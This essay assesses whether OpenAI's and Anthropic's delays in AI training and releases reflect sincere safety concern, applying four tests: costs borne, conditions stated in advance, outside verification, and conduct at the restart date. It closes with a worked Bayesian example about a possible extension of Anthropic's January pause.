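A company's behaviour is evidence of sincerity only if a self-serving company would be less likely to behave the same way. Sincere and self-serving companies could both publish an essay expressing worry, so four other kinds of evidence are more useful.

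How much a company gives up by delaying matters because a company that only wants attention will prefer a gesture that requires little sacrifice. Conditions stated in advance make it harder for the company to declare the work finished when waiting becomes inconvenient. Outside verification shows whether the company waited and did the work. The last test is what the company does when the date arrives, since continuing to wait is harder than promising to wait.

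| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Costs borne | Halted major training runs, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponed pretraining, held back releases, moved over 100 staff |
| Conditions in advance | Clear for stopping, vague for restarting | None published for January |
| Outside verification | Reviewers found weaknesses but had not checked the fixes | Evaluators inside, but no public check of the delay |
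| Conduct at the date | Restarted too early in August, more carefully in October | Not yet known |

Both companies have made sacrifices, though outsiders can't measure how large they were. OpenAI gave up a model, though a flawed one, that it had planned to sell within weeks. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. The best example is the four months it held back Mythos. Tech Trenches notes that the only publicity this brought was a defensive post on X months later. Publicity therefore cannot have been the main reason for that delay. The staff transfers also count in Anthropic's favour. Nolan reports that the first group, of several dozen, moved indefinitely, which is a bigger sacrifice than lending people out until January.

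Anthropic's pause in general releases is harder to assess. Constantin reports that some launches slipped because of it, but the company has not published which ones or by how much. It did release its 5.2 models in November.

Amodei and OpenAI both do worse on stating conditions, and their promises are so vague that they could do almost anything without breaking them. Amodei promised to stop if he no longer believed AI could be safe, but did not specify what evidence would change his mind. On 30 November OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but, as Tech Trenches observes, it set no threshold or timeline and named nobody to enforce the promise.

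Verification would be easy to improve. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company disclosed the pretraining delay during that period, so they may have seen the original schedule. With Anthropic's permission, they could say whether it included a November date. Their published report was about the speed of AI research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Nobody has said publicly who checks that Anthropic observes the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic could log every job that uses a new model and let an evaluator inspect the log.

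Only OpenAI has reached its restart dates. It stopped again 23 days after its August restart, abandoned the model involved and tried to break its own defences before resuming. A self-serving company is unlikely to have done this, so OpenAI's conduct in September is the best evidence of sincerity from either company. It is also evidence that the first restart was unsafe despite OpenAI's sincerity.

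Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, and outsiders would learn more about its sincerity from an extension than from a punctual start. Suppose someone thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, and that a sincere company would extend the delay 40% of the time and a self-serving one 10%. After an extension, that person should raise the chance of sincerity to 80%. After a punctual start, they should lower it only to 40%, because a sincere company might have finished the work. A punctual start could be evidence of sincerity if Anthropic also published the standards its safeguards had met and let an evaluator confirm that they had met them.
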